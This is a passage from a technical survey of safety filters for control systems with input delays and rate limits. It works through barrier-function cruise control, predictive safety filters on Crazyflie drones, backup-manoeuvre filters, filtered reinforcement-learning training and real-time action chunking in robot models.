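which is non-negative exactly when the command is within its limits. With a gain of 1 per second, the filter requires $\dot h_u \ge -h_u$. If the car is braking at $b$, so that $u = -b$, this lets the braking grow at no more than

$$\frac{1.96^2 - b^2}{2b}.$$

The braking command can grow by at most 1.42 m/s³ at 1 m/s² of braking, by at most 0.53 m/s³ at 1.5 m/s², and not at all at full braking. It therefore grows more slowly as it approaches its limit, whereas a clamp would let it grow at the full rate until it reached the limit.

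The state barrier needs an extra step, because the derivative of $h_x$ contains the command but not its rate of change. As with the lagged brake, the remedy is a high-order barrier, $h_e = \dot h_x + h_x$, again with a gain of 1. If $q = v - v_L$ is the closing speed, this gives

$$h_e = h_x - q - \Big(1.8 + \frac{q}{1.96}\Big)u.$$

At the edge of the safe distance, where $h_x = 0$, a car closing at 6 m/s has to brake at 1.23 m/s² or more to keep $h_e$ non-negative.

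The filter evaluates both barriers at the predicted state and picks the allowed rate of change closest to the one the controller requests. This rate enters the calculation linearly even when the plant responds nonlinearly to the command, so the optimisation is easy enough to solve in real time.

### When the two limits conflict

Suppose the controller wants the command to change at a rate $\phi$ and the filter adds a correction $c$, so that $w = \phi + c$. Each barrier then imposes a condition of the form

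$$b_e\,c \ge a_e, \qquad b_u\,c \ge a_u,$$

where $b$ measures how strongly the correction affects the barrier and $a$ how much the barrier demands. If $b_e$ and $b_u$ have the same sign, a large enough correction satisfies both. If they have opposite signs, one condition sets a smallest value for $c$ and the other a largest. Kiss and colleagues show that in this case a solution exists exactly when

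$$a_e\,|b_u| + a_u\,|b_e| \le 0.$$

If $b_e$ or $b_u$ is zero, the correction has no effect on that barrier, so the barrier's condition must hold without it. With several actuators, $b_e$ and $b_u$ are vectors, and the two conditions can conflict only when the vectors point in exactly opposite directions. The 2020 paper on integral barriers assumed that a solution exists.

For a braking car, the distance barrier sets how fast the braking must increase, and the amplitude barrier limits how fast it may increase. The two conflict when the required rate exceeds the allowed rate.

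A simpler distance rule shows how this happens. Without the quadratic term, the car only has to stay 1.8 seconds plus 3 metres behind the car ahead. At 20 m/s, with a gap of 41.5 metres and the brakes already at 1.96 m/s², it satisfies both this rule and the condition on $h_e$. The distance barrier requires the braking to increase at 0.28 m/s³, but the amplitude barrier allows no increase.

Kiss and colleagues say that the quadratic term makes such conflicts less common, but they don't prove that none remain in their example. A short calculation rules them out when the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed. From any state in which both barriers are satisfied and the car is at least as fast as the vehicle ahead, the distance barrier never requires the braking to grow as fast as $1.96 - b$, and the amplitude barrier always permits at least that rate.

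| Present braking $b$ | Growth the distance barrier can require | Growth the amplitude barrier permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | less than 1.46 m/s³ | 3.59 m/s³ |
| 1.0 m/s² | less than 0.96 m/s³ | 1.42 m/s³ |
| 1.5 m/s² | less than 0.46 m/s³ | 0.53 m/s³ |
| 1.9 m/s² | less than 0.06 m/s³ | 0.06 m/s³ |

The quadratic term helps because it makes the car start braking early enough that 1.96 m/s² suffices. Kiss and colleagues instead argue that it shrinks the range of states in which the two limits pull in opposite directions, but their argument depends on a formula for $b_e$ in which the closing speed has the wrong sign. Differentiating their barrier gives $b_e = -(1.8 + q/1.96)$, which is negative whenever the car is closing in, so the two limits pull in opposite directions every time an approaching car brakes.

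Their advice to remove a conflict by tuning the controller's rate $\phi$ doesn't work either. The filter can add any correction, so only the total rate matters, and $\phi$ cancels out of the condition. A learned controller therefore can't leave the filter without a solution, whatever the network proposes.

### Adding a rate limit

The study sets no limit on how fast the command may change. Adding one looks easy, since a limit of $r$ only requires the constraint $-r \le w \le r$ in the same optimisation.

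The difficulty is again whether a solution always exists, and neither Kiss and colleagues nor the 2020 paper proves anything about this. The calculation above partly answers the question for the cruise control example. When the car is coasting or braking, the distance barrier never requires braking to increase at 1.96 m/s³ or more, so a rate limit of 2 m/s³ would allow the required increase.

A rate limit of 2 m/s³ would not be enough for a car that is still accelerating. Suppose the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 6 m/s with a gap of 63.7 metres, and the network is making it accelerate at 1.96 m/s². The distance barrier then requires the command to fall at 4.0 m/s³, twice the limit. The lagged brake had the same problem when the network was commanding acceleration. At this closing speed, the rate limit is safe only if the car is never accelerating at more than about 0.6 m/s² when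 the filter intervenes. A designer could impose that restriction, or use a barrier that intervenes earlier, but would then have to prove that the three limits are compatible throughout the safe set.

### What the tracking law requires of a neural network

The controller's output is a command, but the filter needs a rate of change. Kiss and colleagues convert one into the other with the tracking law

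$$\phi = \frac{\partial k}{\partial x}(x_p)\,f(x_p,u) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\big(k(x_p) - u\big),$$

where $k$ is the nominal controller, whose output the command is supposed to follow. The first term changes the command as fast as the controller's own output is changing. The second removes any remaining difference. With the study's value of $\alpha = 3$ per second, the difference shrinks with a time constant of two thirds of a second.

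In the simulation, $k$ is $24 - v$, so its derivative with respect to speed is always −1. At 20 m/s, $k$ outputs 4 m/s², about twice the acceleration the car is allowed, so the filter has to make large corrections.

The derivative is harder to obtain when a neural network replaces this formula. Training software can compute the derivative of the network's output with respect to its inputs, but the proof requires a smooth tracking law. Many networks use units that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it, so their derivative jumps at every threshold, which smooth units avoid. A network with steep responses, even a smooth one, turns small errors in the measured state into large changes in $\phi$.

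If a network receives distance and speed, the engineer can give it the predicted distance and speed, but a network that drives from camera images would need the image that the camera will record 1.2 seconds later. If a network has learned to allow for the delay because its training included the pending commands, giving it the predicted state would compensate for the delay twice.

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to drop the first term. The command then follows the network's ordinary output with a lag of two thirds of a second. The car drives less well, but the filter can keep it just as safe because it corrects the total rate, whatever the tracking law produces.

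### The simulated car with and without the predictor

Kiss and colleagues compared three runs. Without dead time, the filter kept both the distance and the command within their limits. With 1.2 seconds of dead time and no predictor, the filter reacted to the current gap, braked too late and violated both limits. With the predictor added, the car stayed within both limits. Its acceleration was the same as in the run without dead time but shifted in time, and its speed and distance barrier again followed the same course as in that run.

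The second run violated the amplitude limit even though the amplitude condition involves only the command, which is known exactly despite the delay. Presumably the car reached states where the two barriers conflicted and the filter had no valid solution. A barrier inside an optimisation can't enforce a limit when the optimisation fails, so it makes sense to keep an ordinary clamp as a backup.

Molnar and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler distance rule and a 1-second delay. Their filter without a predictor failed even though the vehicle ahead drove at a constant speed.

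### The delay and the model are never known exactly

This check depends on correctly predicting the car's state when the command takes effect, but the computer has only an estimate of the delay and an approximate model of the car. If it misjudges the delay by 0.1 seconds at 20 m/s, the car is 2 metres from its predicted position. In front of a stationary obstacle, this error reduces the safety distance by the full 2 metres. Behind a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s, the error in the gap is only 0.6 metres.

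Model errors add up in the same way. A downhill slope of 3% adds about 0.29 m/s² of acceleration. If the model ignores the slope, after 1.2 seconds the car is moving 0.35 m/s faster than predicted and needs about 1.7 metres more distance.

Assuming the longest plausible delay was a sensible precaution with lag, but with dead time it can make the prediction too optimistic. Suppose the real delay is 1.2 seconds, the predictor assumes 1.5, and the car has been commanded to brake fully for the last 1.5 seconds. The oldest 0.3 seconds of those commands have already slowed the car, but the predictor counts them again. It therefore predicts more braking than will occur and overestimates the distance barrier by about 1 metre. When the car is coasting, assuming too short a delay makes the prediction too optimistic. A safety margin therefore has to cover errors in both directions.

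The vehicle ahead is often the largest uncertainty, though in the study by Kiss and colleagues it never changes speed. If it braked at 2.5 m/s² during the 1.2 seconds of dead time, it would end up 3 m/s slower and 1.8 metres closer than predicted. At 20 m/s, the following car would then need 59.7 metres instead of 48.2.

Molnar and colleagues simulated a vehicle ahead that brakes at 2 m/s². The filter with a predictor, which assumed that this vehicle would hold a constant speed, failed as soon as the braking started. They repaired it by assuming the vehicle could brake at up to 2.5 m/s² during the 1-second delay. In effect, the filter treated the vehicle as 2.5 m/s slower and 1.25 metres closer than the constant-speed prediction. This kept the distance safe but left the car somewhat further back than necessary.

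### A margin that grows near the limit

A fixed margin makes a car cautious even when it has plenty of room. Kiss and colleagues use one that grows as a barrier approaches zero. They add to each condition the term

$$r = e^{-\lambda h}\big(\mu_0\,|b| + \sigma_0\,b^2\big),$$

where $h$ is the barrier's value and $\mu_0$, $\sigma_0$ and $\lambda$ are tuning parameters. For the distance barrier at 20 m/s, their values make the car increase its braking faster than before by 1.49 m/s³ at the limit. At $h_e = 20$ the extra is 0.55 m/s³, and at $h_e = 60$ it is less than 0.1.

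The test of the margin used a predictor that assumed a delay of 0.6 seconds when the real delay was 1.2 seconds. Without the margin, the filter let the car get too close. With it, the filter intervened earlier and kept the car within both limits.

The theorem behind the margin is stated in terms of $\delta$, the amount by which the wrong prediction changes the rate that the filter chooses. If $\delta$ never exceeds the $\mu_0$ of either barrier, the car stays within both limits. If it does, the car can leave the safe set, but only by a limited amount. For example, with a $\delta$ of 2 m/s³ and the study's values for the distance barrier, the car could come up to 2.2 metres closer than the required distance.

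The study sets $\mu_0$ to 1.0 m/s³ for distance but only 0.2 m/s³ for amplitude. If the delay is misjudged by 0.6 seconds at a closing speed of 6 m/s, the predicted gap is wrong by 3.6 metres. That error alone changes the rate the distance barrier allows by about 0.7 m/s³. The simulation therefore seems to lie outside the range in which the strict guarantee covers both limits, and its good result is evidence about that run only.

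The margin can also recreate the conflict between the two limits. Kiss and colleagues warn that barriers that are compatible without margins may not be compatible with them, and this happens with their own values. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 48.2 metres and braking at 1.23 m/s² is exactly on the edge of the safe set. With the margins, the distance barrier requires the braking to increase at 1.39 m/s³ or more, while the amplitude barrier allows at most 0.65 m/s³. The theorem needs a solution at every state in the set, and here there is none, although the simulated car presumably never reached such a state because the margin makes it brake earlier. Both barriers would be easier to satisfy with weaker margins or a car that can brake harder than a fifth of gravity.

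The size of $\delta$ also depends on the learned controller. Since the tracking law contains the network's derivative, a network whose response changes abruptly can turn a small prediction error into a large error in the rate. The cancellation that protects feasibility doesn't help here, because the filter uses the wrong state.

### Estimating the delay while driving

The computer can also estimate the delay. In *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation*, Kim, Daş and colleagues (2024) choose a trial value for the delay and use it, along with the car's state a short time ago and the recorded commands, to calculate the car's current state. They then compare the result with the measured state and adjust the trial value to reduce the difference.

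An estimate of the delay gives no guarantee by itself, so the method also keeps an interval that contains the true delay. It solves two further optimisations to find the shortest and longest delays that could explain the measured motion, given a known bound on the estimation error. The interval never widens, and the filter reduces its safety margin as the interval shrinks.

Kim and colleagues simulated two trucks that exchange data by radio. The true delay was 0.5 seconds, and the filter started with a delay estimate of zero and allowed for an error of up to 2 seconds. In runs with delays from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, an earlier method with a fixed bound kept the following truck on average 4.4 metres further back than the distance rule required. The new method reduced the average excess to 0.5 metres. The paper reports a reduction of 99.78%, but the reduction calculated from its averages is about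 88%.

The method cannot narrow down the delay while the command is constant, because the predicted motion is then the same for every possible delay. After a truck has cruised steadily for ten minutes, the estimate of its brake delay may be little better than when it set off. An engineer could add small test commands, though they would make the ride somewhat less comfortable.

A more serious restriction is that the proof assumes a constant delay and an exact model. Radio delays vary, and if the true delay moves outside the interval after the interval has shrunk, the interval can't widen again and the guarantee is lost. Kim and colleagues leave varying delays and model errors to future work.

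The proof also assumes a bound on how fast the command changes, which a hard rate limit on the network would supply. The rate limit also limits the error caused by misjudging the delay. With a rate limit of 2 m/s³ and a delay estimate that is off by 0.1 seconds, the acceleration that the predictor assumes differs from the real one by at most 0.2 m/s² at any moment. Without a rate limit, the network could switch from full acceleration to full braking, and the difference would be 3.9 m/s² for 0.1 seconds.

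### Looking past a delay that the model leaves out

Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, do without both the delay and the pending commands. Their filter assumes that the plant responds at once and that the new command will stay constant for $\ell$ steps. It then requires

$$h(x_{k+\ell}) \ge \gamma\,h(x_k),$$

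with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The designer has to choose a horizon $\ell$ that is longer than the real delay, so a rough upper limit on the delay is enough.

Their simplest example is an object whose command sets its acceleration, with a delay of one step and a speed limit of 0.5. For the speed limit, the filter's condition reduces to

$$u \le \frac{1-\gamma}{\ell}\,(0.5 - v),$$

if each step lasts one second. Suppose the controller always accelerates as hard as the filter allows and $\gamma$ is 0.6, as in the paper. With a horizon of one step, the object may use 40% of the remaining speed at each step. Because of the delay, the filter approves new acceleration before the last one has shown up in the speed, and the object reaches 0.56. With a horizon of three steps it may use only 13%, and it approaches 0.5 without exceeding it. The longer horizon doesn't predict the delay at all. It makes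 the filter so gradual that the delay no longer matters.

The larger test was a simulated bicopter, an aircraft with two rotors that flies in a vertical plane. The filter limited its position, and limited its speed to 0.3 m/s horizontally and 0.4 m/s vertically, but had no model of how the aircraft tilts. The bicopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so its response is delayed, although the delay is more like a lag than a dead time. Paredes Salazar and colleagues report that the bicopter stayed within all the limits with horizons of 0.1 seconds horizontally and 0.4 seconds vertically. When its target lay outside the permitted area, it stayed inside. They haven't yet tested the filter on a real aircraft.

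No theorem covers these results. The proof applies to a substitute system in which each command stays constant for the whole horizon, but the filter issues a new command at every step while older ones are still pending. The filter also places no limit on the command itself.

Even without delay, the check can miss violations because it covers only the end of the horizon. Suppose the simple object is at its position limit of 8 and still moving outwards at 0.5. The filter classifies this state as safe because all the limits are satisfied. With a horizon of three steps, a braking command of one third would bring the object back to exactly 8 by the end, but it would reach 8.33 in between. The filter couldn't choose that command in this state anyway, because its condition on the lower speed limit allows braking of at most 0.13. A predictive controller that checks every step of a planned sequence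 would detect the overshoot in advance, but it has to solve a larger optimisation problem each time.

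## A quadrotor under predictive control: keeping a backup plan within the limits

A predictive safety filter checks every step of its horizon, unlike the filter by Paredes Salazar and colleagues. It accepts the network's command only if a full sequence of later commands can keep the plant within all its limits and bring it into a final set, where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the filter sends the closest command for which such a sequence exists.

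The rest of the sequence is a backup plan. The plant seldom carries it out, because one step later the network proposes another command and the filter looks for a new plan. The method comes from model predictive control (MPC), which normally plans the best way to do a task, but the filter only has to show that a safe way to continue exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed it as a layer that makes a plant safe for any reinforcement learning algorithm. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, tested it on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor helicopter. As far as they knew, theirs was only the second test of such a filter on a real robot.

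### Pending commands as the start of the plan

Neither of these filters includes dead time or a hard rate limit, but both fit into the same optimisation. Suppose the dead time is $k$ steps, and let $v_i$ be the command that takes effect $i$ steps from now. The first $k$ of these are pending and can't change, so $v_k$ is the new command. The filter chooses $N$ new commands, $v_k$ to $v_{N+k-1}$, to minimise

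$$\|v_k-u_{\text{net}}\|^2$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
&x_0=x_t,\qquad v_i=u_{t-k+i} && \text{for } i=0,\dots,k-1,\\
&x_{i+1}=f(x_i,v_i),\qquad x_i\in X && \text{for } i=0,\dots,N-1,\\
&u_{\min}\le v_i\le u_{\max},\qquad |v_i-v_{i-1}|\le rT && \text{for } i=k,\dots,N+k-1,\\
&(x_N,\,v_N,\dots,v_{N+k-1})\in S_f.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line sets the present state and the pending commands. The second runs the model forward and keeps each predicted state in $X$, the set of allowed states. The third applies the amplitude limit to each new command and the rate limit between consecutive commands, including between the last command sent and the first new one. The last line requires the plan to end in the final set $S_f$, which is defined over the state and the commands still pending at that moment, or over the state and the last command if there is no dead time.

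The first $k$ steps of the plan do the same calculation as a predictor like the one Kiss and colleagues use, so a separate predictor is unnecessary. These steps also check the states along the way, including those that no new command can affect.

### The last safe position

Suppose an object's position grows by $0.1u$ each step and must not exceed 1. The command $u$ is currently at its maximum of 1 and can change by at most 0.2 per step.

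Without delay or a rate limit, the last safe position is 1.0, since a command of zero stops the object at once. With the rate limit, the fastest way to stop is to send 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. These commands add up to 2, so the object moves another 0.2 and the last safe position is 0.8. Adding two steps of dead time lowers it to 0.6, because two pending commands of 1 first move the object by 0.2.

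| Restrictions | Movement from pending commands | Movement while the command falls | Last safe position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rate limit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Two steps of dead time | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A filter that accounts for only one of the two would treat 0.8 as safe, and the object would end up at 1.2.

When the optimisation includes both restrictions, the filter starts to intervene just before the last safe position. If both pending commands are 1, the network can still send another 1 at position 0.5. At 0.55 the filter reduces the command to 0.9, and at 0.6 the only possible command is 0.8.

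### Reusing the previous plan

The filter also has to find a valid plan at every later step, and the previous plan provides one. When the object is at 0.6, the plan is 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, where the first two commands are pending. One step later, the object is at 0.7 and the pending commands are 1 and 0.8. The remaining commands of the old plan are still valid, and adding a zero at the end restores the plan to its full length.

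*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) proves recursive feasibility for plants without dead time by taking the old plan, dropping the command that has taken effect, keeping the others and adding one from the known controller. The argument still holds with dead time because the command that the filter has just sent becomes the newest fixed entry in the next plan, so the fixed entries always match the old plan.

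The added command also has to satisfy the rate limit, so the final set has to restrict more than the position. Suppose it only required the position to be at most 1. With the rate limit and no dead time, a plan could then end at 1.0 with a last command of 1. The next command could be no lower than 0.8, so the object would move to 1.08 and keep going.

Adding the last command to the final set solves this problem only if there is no dead time. With two steps of dead time, a plan could end at 1.0 with a last command of zero while an earlier command of 0.2 is still pending, and the object would move to 1.02. The final set therefore has to cover the position, the last command and all other pending commands together.

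The simplest such set contains every position up to 1 with all pending commands at zero. It requires a long plan, because bringing the command down from 1 and clearing the queue takes six new commands. With only five, the filter would find no valid plan even at position 0. A larger final set could include every combination of position and pending commands from which the object still stops in time if the command falls by 0.2 per step. A plan with a single new command would be enough, but the engineer has to work out this set in advance, which is hard for a complicated plant.

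### When the model is wrong

The proof assumes that the plant moves exactly as the model predicts. For an inexact model, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume a known bound on the error in each step. The filter then plans with a set of possible states instead of a single one, and the whole set must stay within the limits.

Dead time increases the required margin. Suppose wind can push the object by up to 0.01 in each step. Without dead time or a rate limit, the filter can correct for each push with the next command, so a margin of 0.01 is enough. With two steps of dead time, two more pushes can occur before the correction takes effect, so the margin has to be 0.03.

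When the filter fails to find a plan, the 2018 version keeps following the previous plan towards the final set, recalculating it over a horizon one step shorter each time. When the horizon runs out, the known controller takes over. This works if the model is accurate, but not if an unexpected disturbance has made the previous plan unsafe.

Suppose a gust pushes the object from 0.6 to 0.65 while two commands of 1 are pending. The object will reach at least 1.05 whatever the filter does. In 2021 Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed that the filter first calculate the smallest unavoidable violation and then, among the commands that cause no larger violation, choose the one closest to the network's. They also tighten the limits progressively along the plan and use a barrier function at its end. They prove that with these additions the plant returns towards the states in which the original filter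 works, which simply allowing small violations wouldn't guarantee.

The amplitude limits on the commands stay hard throughout. In a version with delay, the rate limit and the pending commands would also have to stay fixed, because relaxing them in the calculation wouldn't change what the actuator can do.

### Chattering at the boundary

A filter that minimises only the next correction tends to intervene late. The network drives the plant close to the boundary, and the filter then pushes it back with a large correction. The network's next command is safe again, so the filter lets it through and the cycle repeats, which engineers call chattering. Chattering can threaten safety because rapid changes in the command may cause larger model errors than those measured in smoother motion.

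Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues produced it on purpose. They asked the Crazyflie to fly 1.5 metres to either side of a centre point every 10 seconds, a path that reaches 0.94 m/s, but limited its position to 0.75 metres either way and its speed to 0.5 m/s. The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, which is a classical controller, not a neural network. It sent a target position 25 times a second, and the drone's own software steered towards that target.

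Their remedy is to minimise the corrections over the next $M$ steps:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^{\,j}\,\|\pi(\bar x_j)-v_j\|^2.$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller and $\bar x_j$ is the state the model predicts after $j$ steps under $\pi$ without the filter. The filter can therefore detect early that the controller is driving the state toward the boundary, and spread the correction over several steps. The limits and the final set are unchanged, so the proof of recursive feasibility still applies. But the filter needs a copy of the controller to simulate, so the method doesn't suit a human pilot.

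They flew each version five times:

| Filter | Total change in the commands (m/s) | Largest correction | Steps with a correction, of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| One step | 30.26 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on changes | 15.86 | 0.44 m | 299 |
| Ten steps | 6.18 | 0.30 m | 194 |

The drone's average swing near the boundary shrank from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6. The ten-step filter intervened more than twice as often as the one-step filter, but more gently.

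The penalty on changes also made the commands smoother, but it altered many that were already safe. In a simulation in which the controller made fast but harmless movements, the penalised filter pulled the system well off its path, while the multi-step filter did not interfere. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues decided against a hard rate limit because it needs careful tuning and does not prevent oscillations whose changes are smaller than the limit. An actuator with a maximum speed needs the limit anyway, and the multi-step objective can be used alongside it.

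The experiment included lag but no dead time. The drone model came from test flights and describes how position and speed respond to a new target. In this model, the drone starts to move in the first step and covers half the distance in about half a second. Any dead time in the real system would have counted as model error. The flights therefore support the multi-step objective, but they don't test a plan that starts with pending commands.

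Dead time missing from the model can cause chattering by itself. Suppose the object from the example has two steps of dead time, no rate limit, and can also move backwards with commands down to −1. Its filter ignores the delay. At 0.9 the filter passes another command of 1 because it predicts that the object will then stop at 1.0. Two more commands of 1 are already pending, so the object goes on to 1.2. The filter then sends −1 until the position is back at 1.0, by which time two commands of −1 are pending, and the object retreats to 0.8. This ten-step cycle repeats as long as the network keeps commanding 1. A multi-step objective based on the same model might soften the swings, but the fix is to include the pending commands in the plan.

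### Training with the filter switched on

A network trained without the filter may respond badly to the filter's corrections. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) made three changes to the training of a network controlling a simulated Crazyflie. They filtered the network's commands, subtracted from its reward a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, and started every episode in a state from which the filter had a valid plan. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that slightly exceeded its position limits. The highest possible score was 250.

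| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Change in the commands (m/s) | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |

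The clearest benefit is that the drone hardly ever broke a limit during training, which matters most when training happens on a real machine. The few violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the optimisation always had a solution. The network trained with the filter scored only 4 points higher than the best network trained without one, and scores typically varied by about 14 points.

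Some networks came to depend on the filter. With a weak penalty on corrections, removing the filter cut the score from above 210 to 31 or less. With a penalty of 10, removing it didn't lower the average score, but every network still broke limits. In the *CBF-RL* experiments, networks also needed a separate incentive to stay safe.

With the filter, learning took fewer steps but more computation. The fastest unfiltered network took 1.8 times as many steps to pass a score of 200 as the fastest filtered one, but each step took about five times as long with the filter. In a more detailed simulation, which was already slow without the filter, adding it increased the time per step by only about 13%.

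The researchers then flew networks trained in that simulation on a real Crazyflie. Out of a possible 375, a network trained with the filter scored 316, one trained with a strong penalty for violations scored 312, and one trained with neither scored 264. For these flights the filter used a statistical bound of 0.052 on the model error, which left out outliers. The largest observed error was 0.127. The smaller bound made the filter less cautious, but it also means that the assumption behind the safety proof didn't strictly hold.

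With dead time, the network would also need the pending commands as inputs, because the filter's corrections depend on them.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) drops both the penalty and the plant model. One network, the filter, learns to correct unsafe commands. A second network, whose commands pass through the filter, learns the task from the ordinary reward alone. If no safe command seems to exist, the filter chooses the one with the least predicted harm. In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints stayed safe 99.95% of the time while walking near a protected area, and kept 97% of the score it had without the filter. After a strong push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person it had to avoid. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the policies on a real humanoid, but they state that the learned filter gives no formal guarantee.

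*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) goes further and removes the filter after training. Groups of three or five Crazyflie drones then flew among obstacles without it. In one tight layout, two of them touched in a central opening. The drones had followed their commands correctly, but the network had steered them into each other. A runtime check of the commands could have caught this.

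Another way to avoid the filter is to restrict what the network can choose. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the network selects only from a finite set of feedback controllers that all keep the aircraft in the same safe set, so any choice is safe. The proof covers the nominal model, and sensing delay is tested only in simulation. A version that accounts for delay would need controllers that are safe for every possible queue of pending commands.

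### Testing a single backup manoeuvre

A backup-controller filter tests only the plan that a fixed emergency controller would follow, whereas a predictive filter searches through many possible plans. The emergency plan could be full braking for a car, or stopping and then hovering for a drone. A state counts as safe if the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a small set of states that is easy to verify.

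Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, extend this to dead time. Their filter predicts the state in which the new command will take effect and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. As with the cruise control filter, the proof assumes that the plant stays safe until the command takes effect. They tested the filter in a detailed simulation of a Segway, an unstable two-wheeled vehicle. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter's barrier condition sometimes has no solution, but the backup controller can then take over.

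The safe set depends on the backup manoeuvre. In the position example, a backup that lowers the command by 0.2 per step gives the same last safe position as the full search, 0.6. If the backup lowers it by only 0.1 per step, the object moves another 0.45 after the pending commands have acted, so the last safe position falls to 0.35. The manoeuvre also has to start from the last command sent, because a backup that immediately orders a full stop would look safe in the simulation but break the rate limit in practice.

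Recent work makes these filters less restrictive. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several backup manoeuvres in parallel, so the drone can, for example, climb over an obstacle when stopping isn't safe. Its model includes motor lag and motor speed limits. In two test flights, one with 10 moving virtual obstacles and one with 12, a real quadrotor reached all its waypoints. The filter received the obstacles' exact positions, so the flights didn't test how well it handles perception errors. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) starts with a small final set around hovering and enlarges it during operation, so later backup manoeuvres can be shorter. Its example so far is a simulated quadrotor descending through a narrow slot.

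### Preview of the road ahead

Neither a search nor a backup manoeuvre helps if the prediction leaves out something outside the plant, such as a bend in the road. Pati, Hwang and Yong's *Limited Preview Control Barrier Functions for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems with Input Delays* adds measurements of what lies ahead to the prediction. The preview has to reach further than the delay so that the filter can predict the state in which its command will act. For a car travelling at 20 m/s with half a second of dead time, the preview has to cover the curvature of more than the next 10 metres of road. Beyond sensor range, the filter assumes the worst curvature within a known bound.

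Pati and colleagues also include the largest permitted command in their barrier, which guarantees that the filter has a solution. They first replace the nonlinear plant with a linear model and add the largest approximation error to the safety margin. This gives an explicit formula for the barrier, so the filter doesn't have to search for a whole plan at every step. The filter is more cautious when the approximation is poor, and it limits the size of the command but not how fast the command changes. They tested the filter in a lane-keeping simulation.

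### Robots that commit actions in advance

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that the model π0 spends 46 milliseconds processing its inputs on a fast graphics card before it starts to generate actions. The robot needs a new action every 20 milliseconds.

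Such models therefore produce the batches of actions described at the start, called chunks. The robot can stop while the model calculates the next chunk, but this causes visible pauses. If the robot keeps moving, the new chunk may not fit the old one. For example, if the old chunk steers an arm over an obstacle and the new one steers it under, switching halfway through would cause a violent jerk.

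Real-time chunking, Black and colleagues' method, starts calculating the next chunk of actions early and fixes the actions that the robot will carry out in the meantime. If the calculation takes $d$ steps, the first $d$ actions of the new chunk must equal those from the old one. The model fills in the rest to match, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. In one illustration with 16 actions and a delay of four steps, the first four actions are fixed. The next seven can change, but the method pulls them towards the old chunk with decreasing strength, and the last five are new.

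The robot carries out $s$ actions from each chunk of $H$ before it switches, where

$$d\le s\le H-d.$$

If $s$ is too small, the next chunk isn't ready in time, and if it is too large, the old chunk runs out before the new one arrives. In tests with two-armed robots, the method worked with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, even when the task was lighting a match.

The fixed actions play the same role as the pending commands in the predictive filter. Unlike the filter, the method has no model of the robot's motion and no hard limits. It encourages smooth transitions but doesn't enforce a maximum change between actions, so it still needs a rate limiter.

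Filling in the chunk also takes time. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model with simulated delays and gives it the fixed actions as an input. This cut the average delay on a real robot from 135 to 108 milliseconds, or from about seven steps to five, with similar success at folding boxes and making espresso. In simulation it did better than the original method at delays of two steps or more. The engineer has to choose the range of delays before training, and the model can't use the weaker pull towards the rest of the old chunk, only the fixed actions. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds that pull to the training.

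Other work from 2026 tries to use newer information. *PACT-VLA* (2026) generates several chunks and uses the camera images that arrive during the calculation to choose between them. *NAT* (2026) generates actions in order, so the robot can start on the first ones before the model has finished the chunk. The delay figures in this field can be too low for a safety calculation. For instance, *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) leaves out the time the camera needs to deliver an image.

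A fast filter between the robot's memory and its motors can use a fresh measurement to change a committed action that is still in memory. Once the action is on its way to the motors, no filter can change it, and only then is it strictly a pending command. A fast filter therefore doesn't have to count the model's computing time as dead time. But when it changes an action, it has to report the new action to the model, or the model will continue its next chunk from a movement that never took place.

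A filter that works on whole chunks loses this advantage. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes one that steers the arm around a bottle by correcting each chunk from π0 before the robot begins it. If someone moves the bottle while a chunk is running, the filter can't respond until the next one. Its safety condition is also soft, so the optimisation may violate it and incur a penalty. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026) uses simpler checks on a robot whose model runs on a remote server. The robot rejects chunks that arrive too late and commands that arrive after an emergency stop. These checks prevent it from acting on old information, but they don't guarantee that doing nothing instead is safe.

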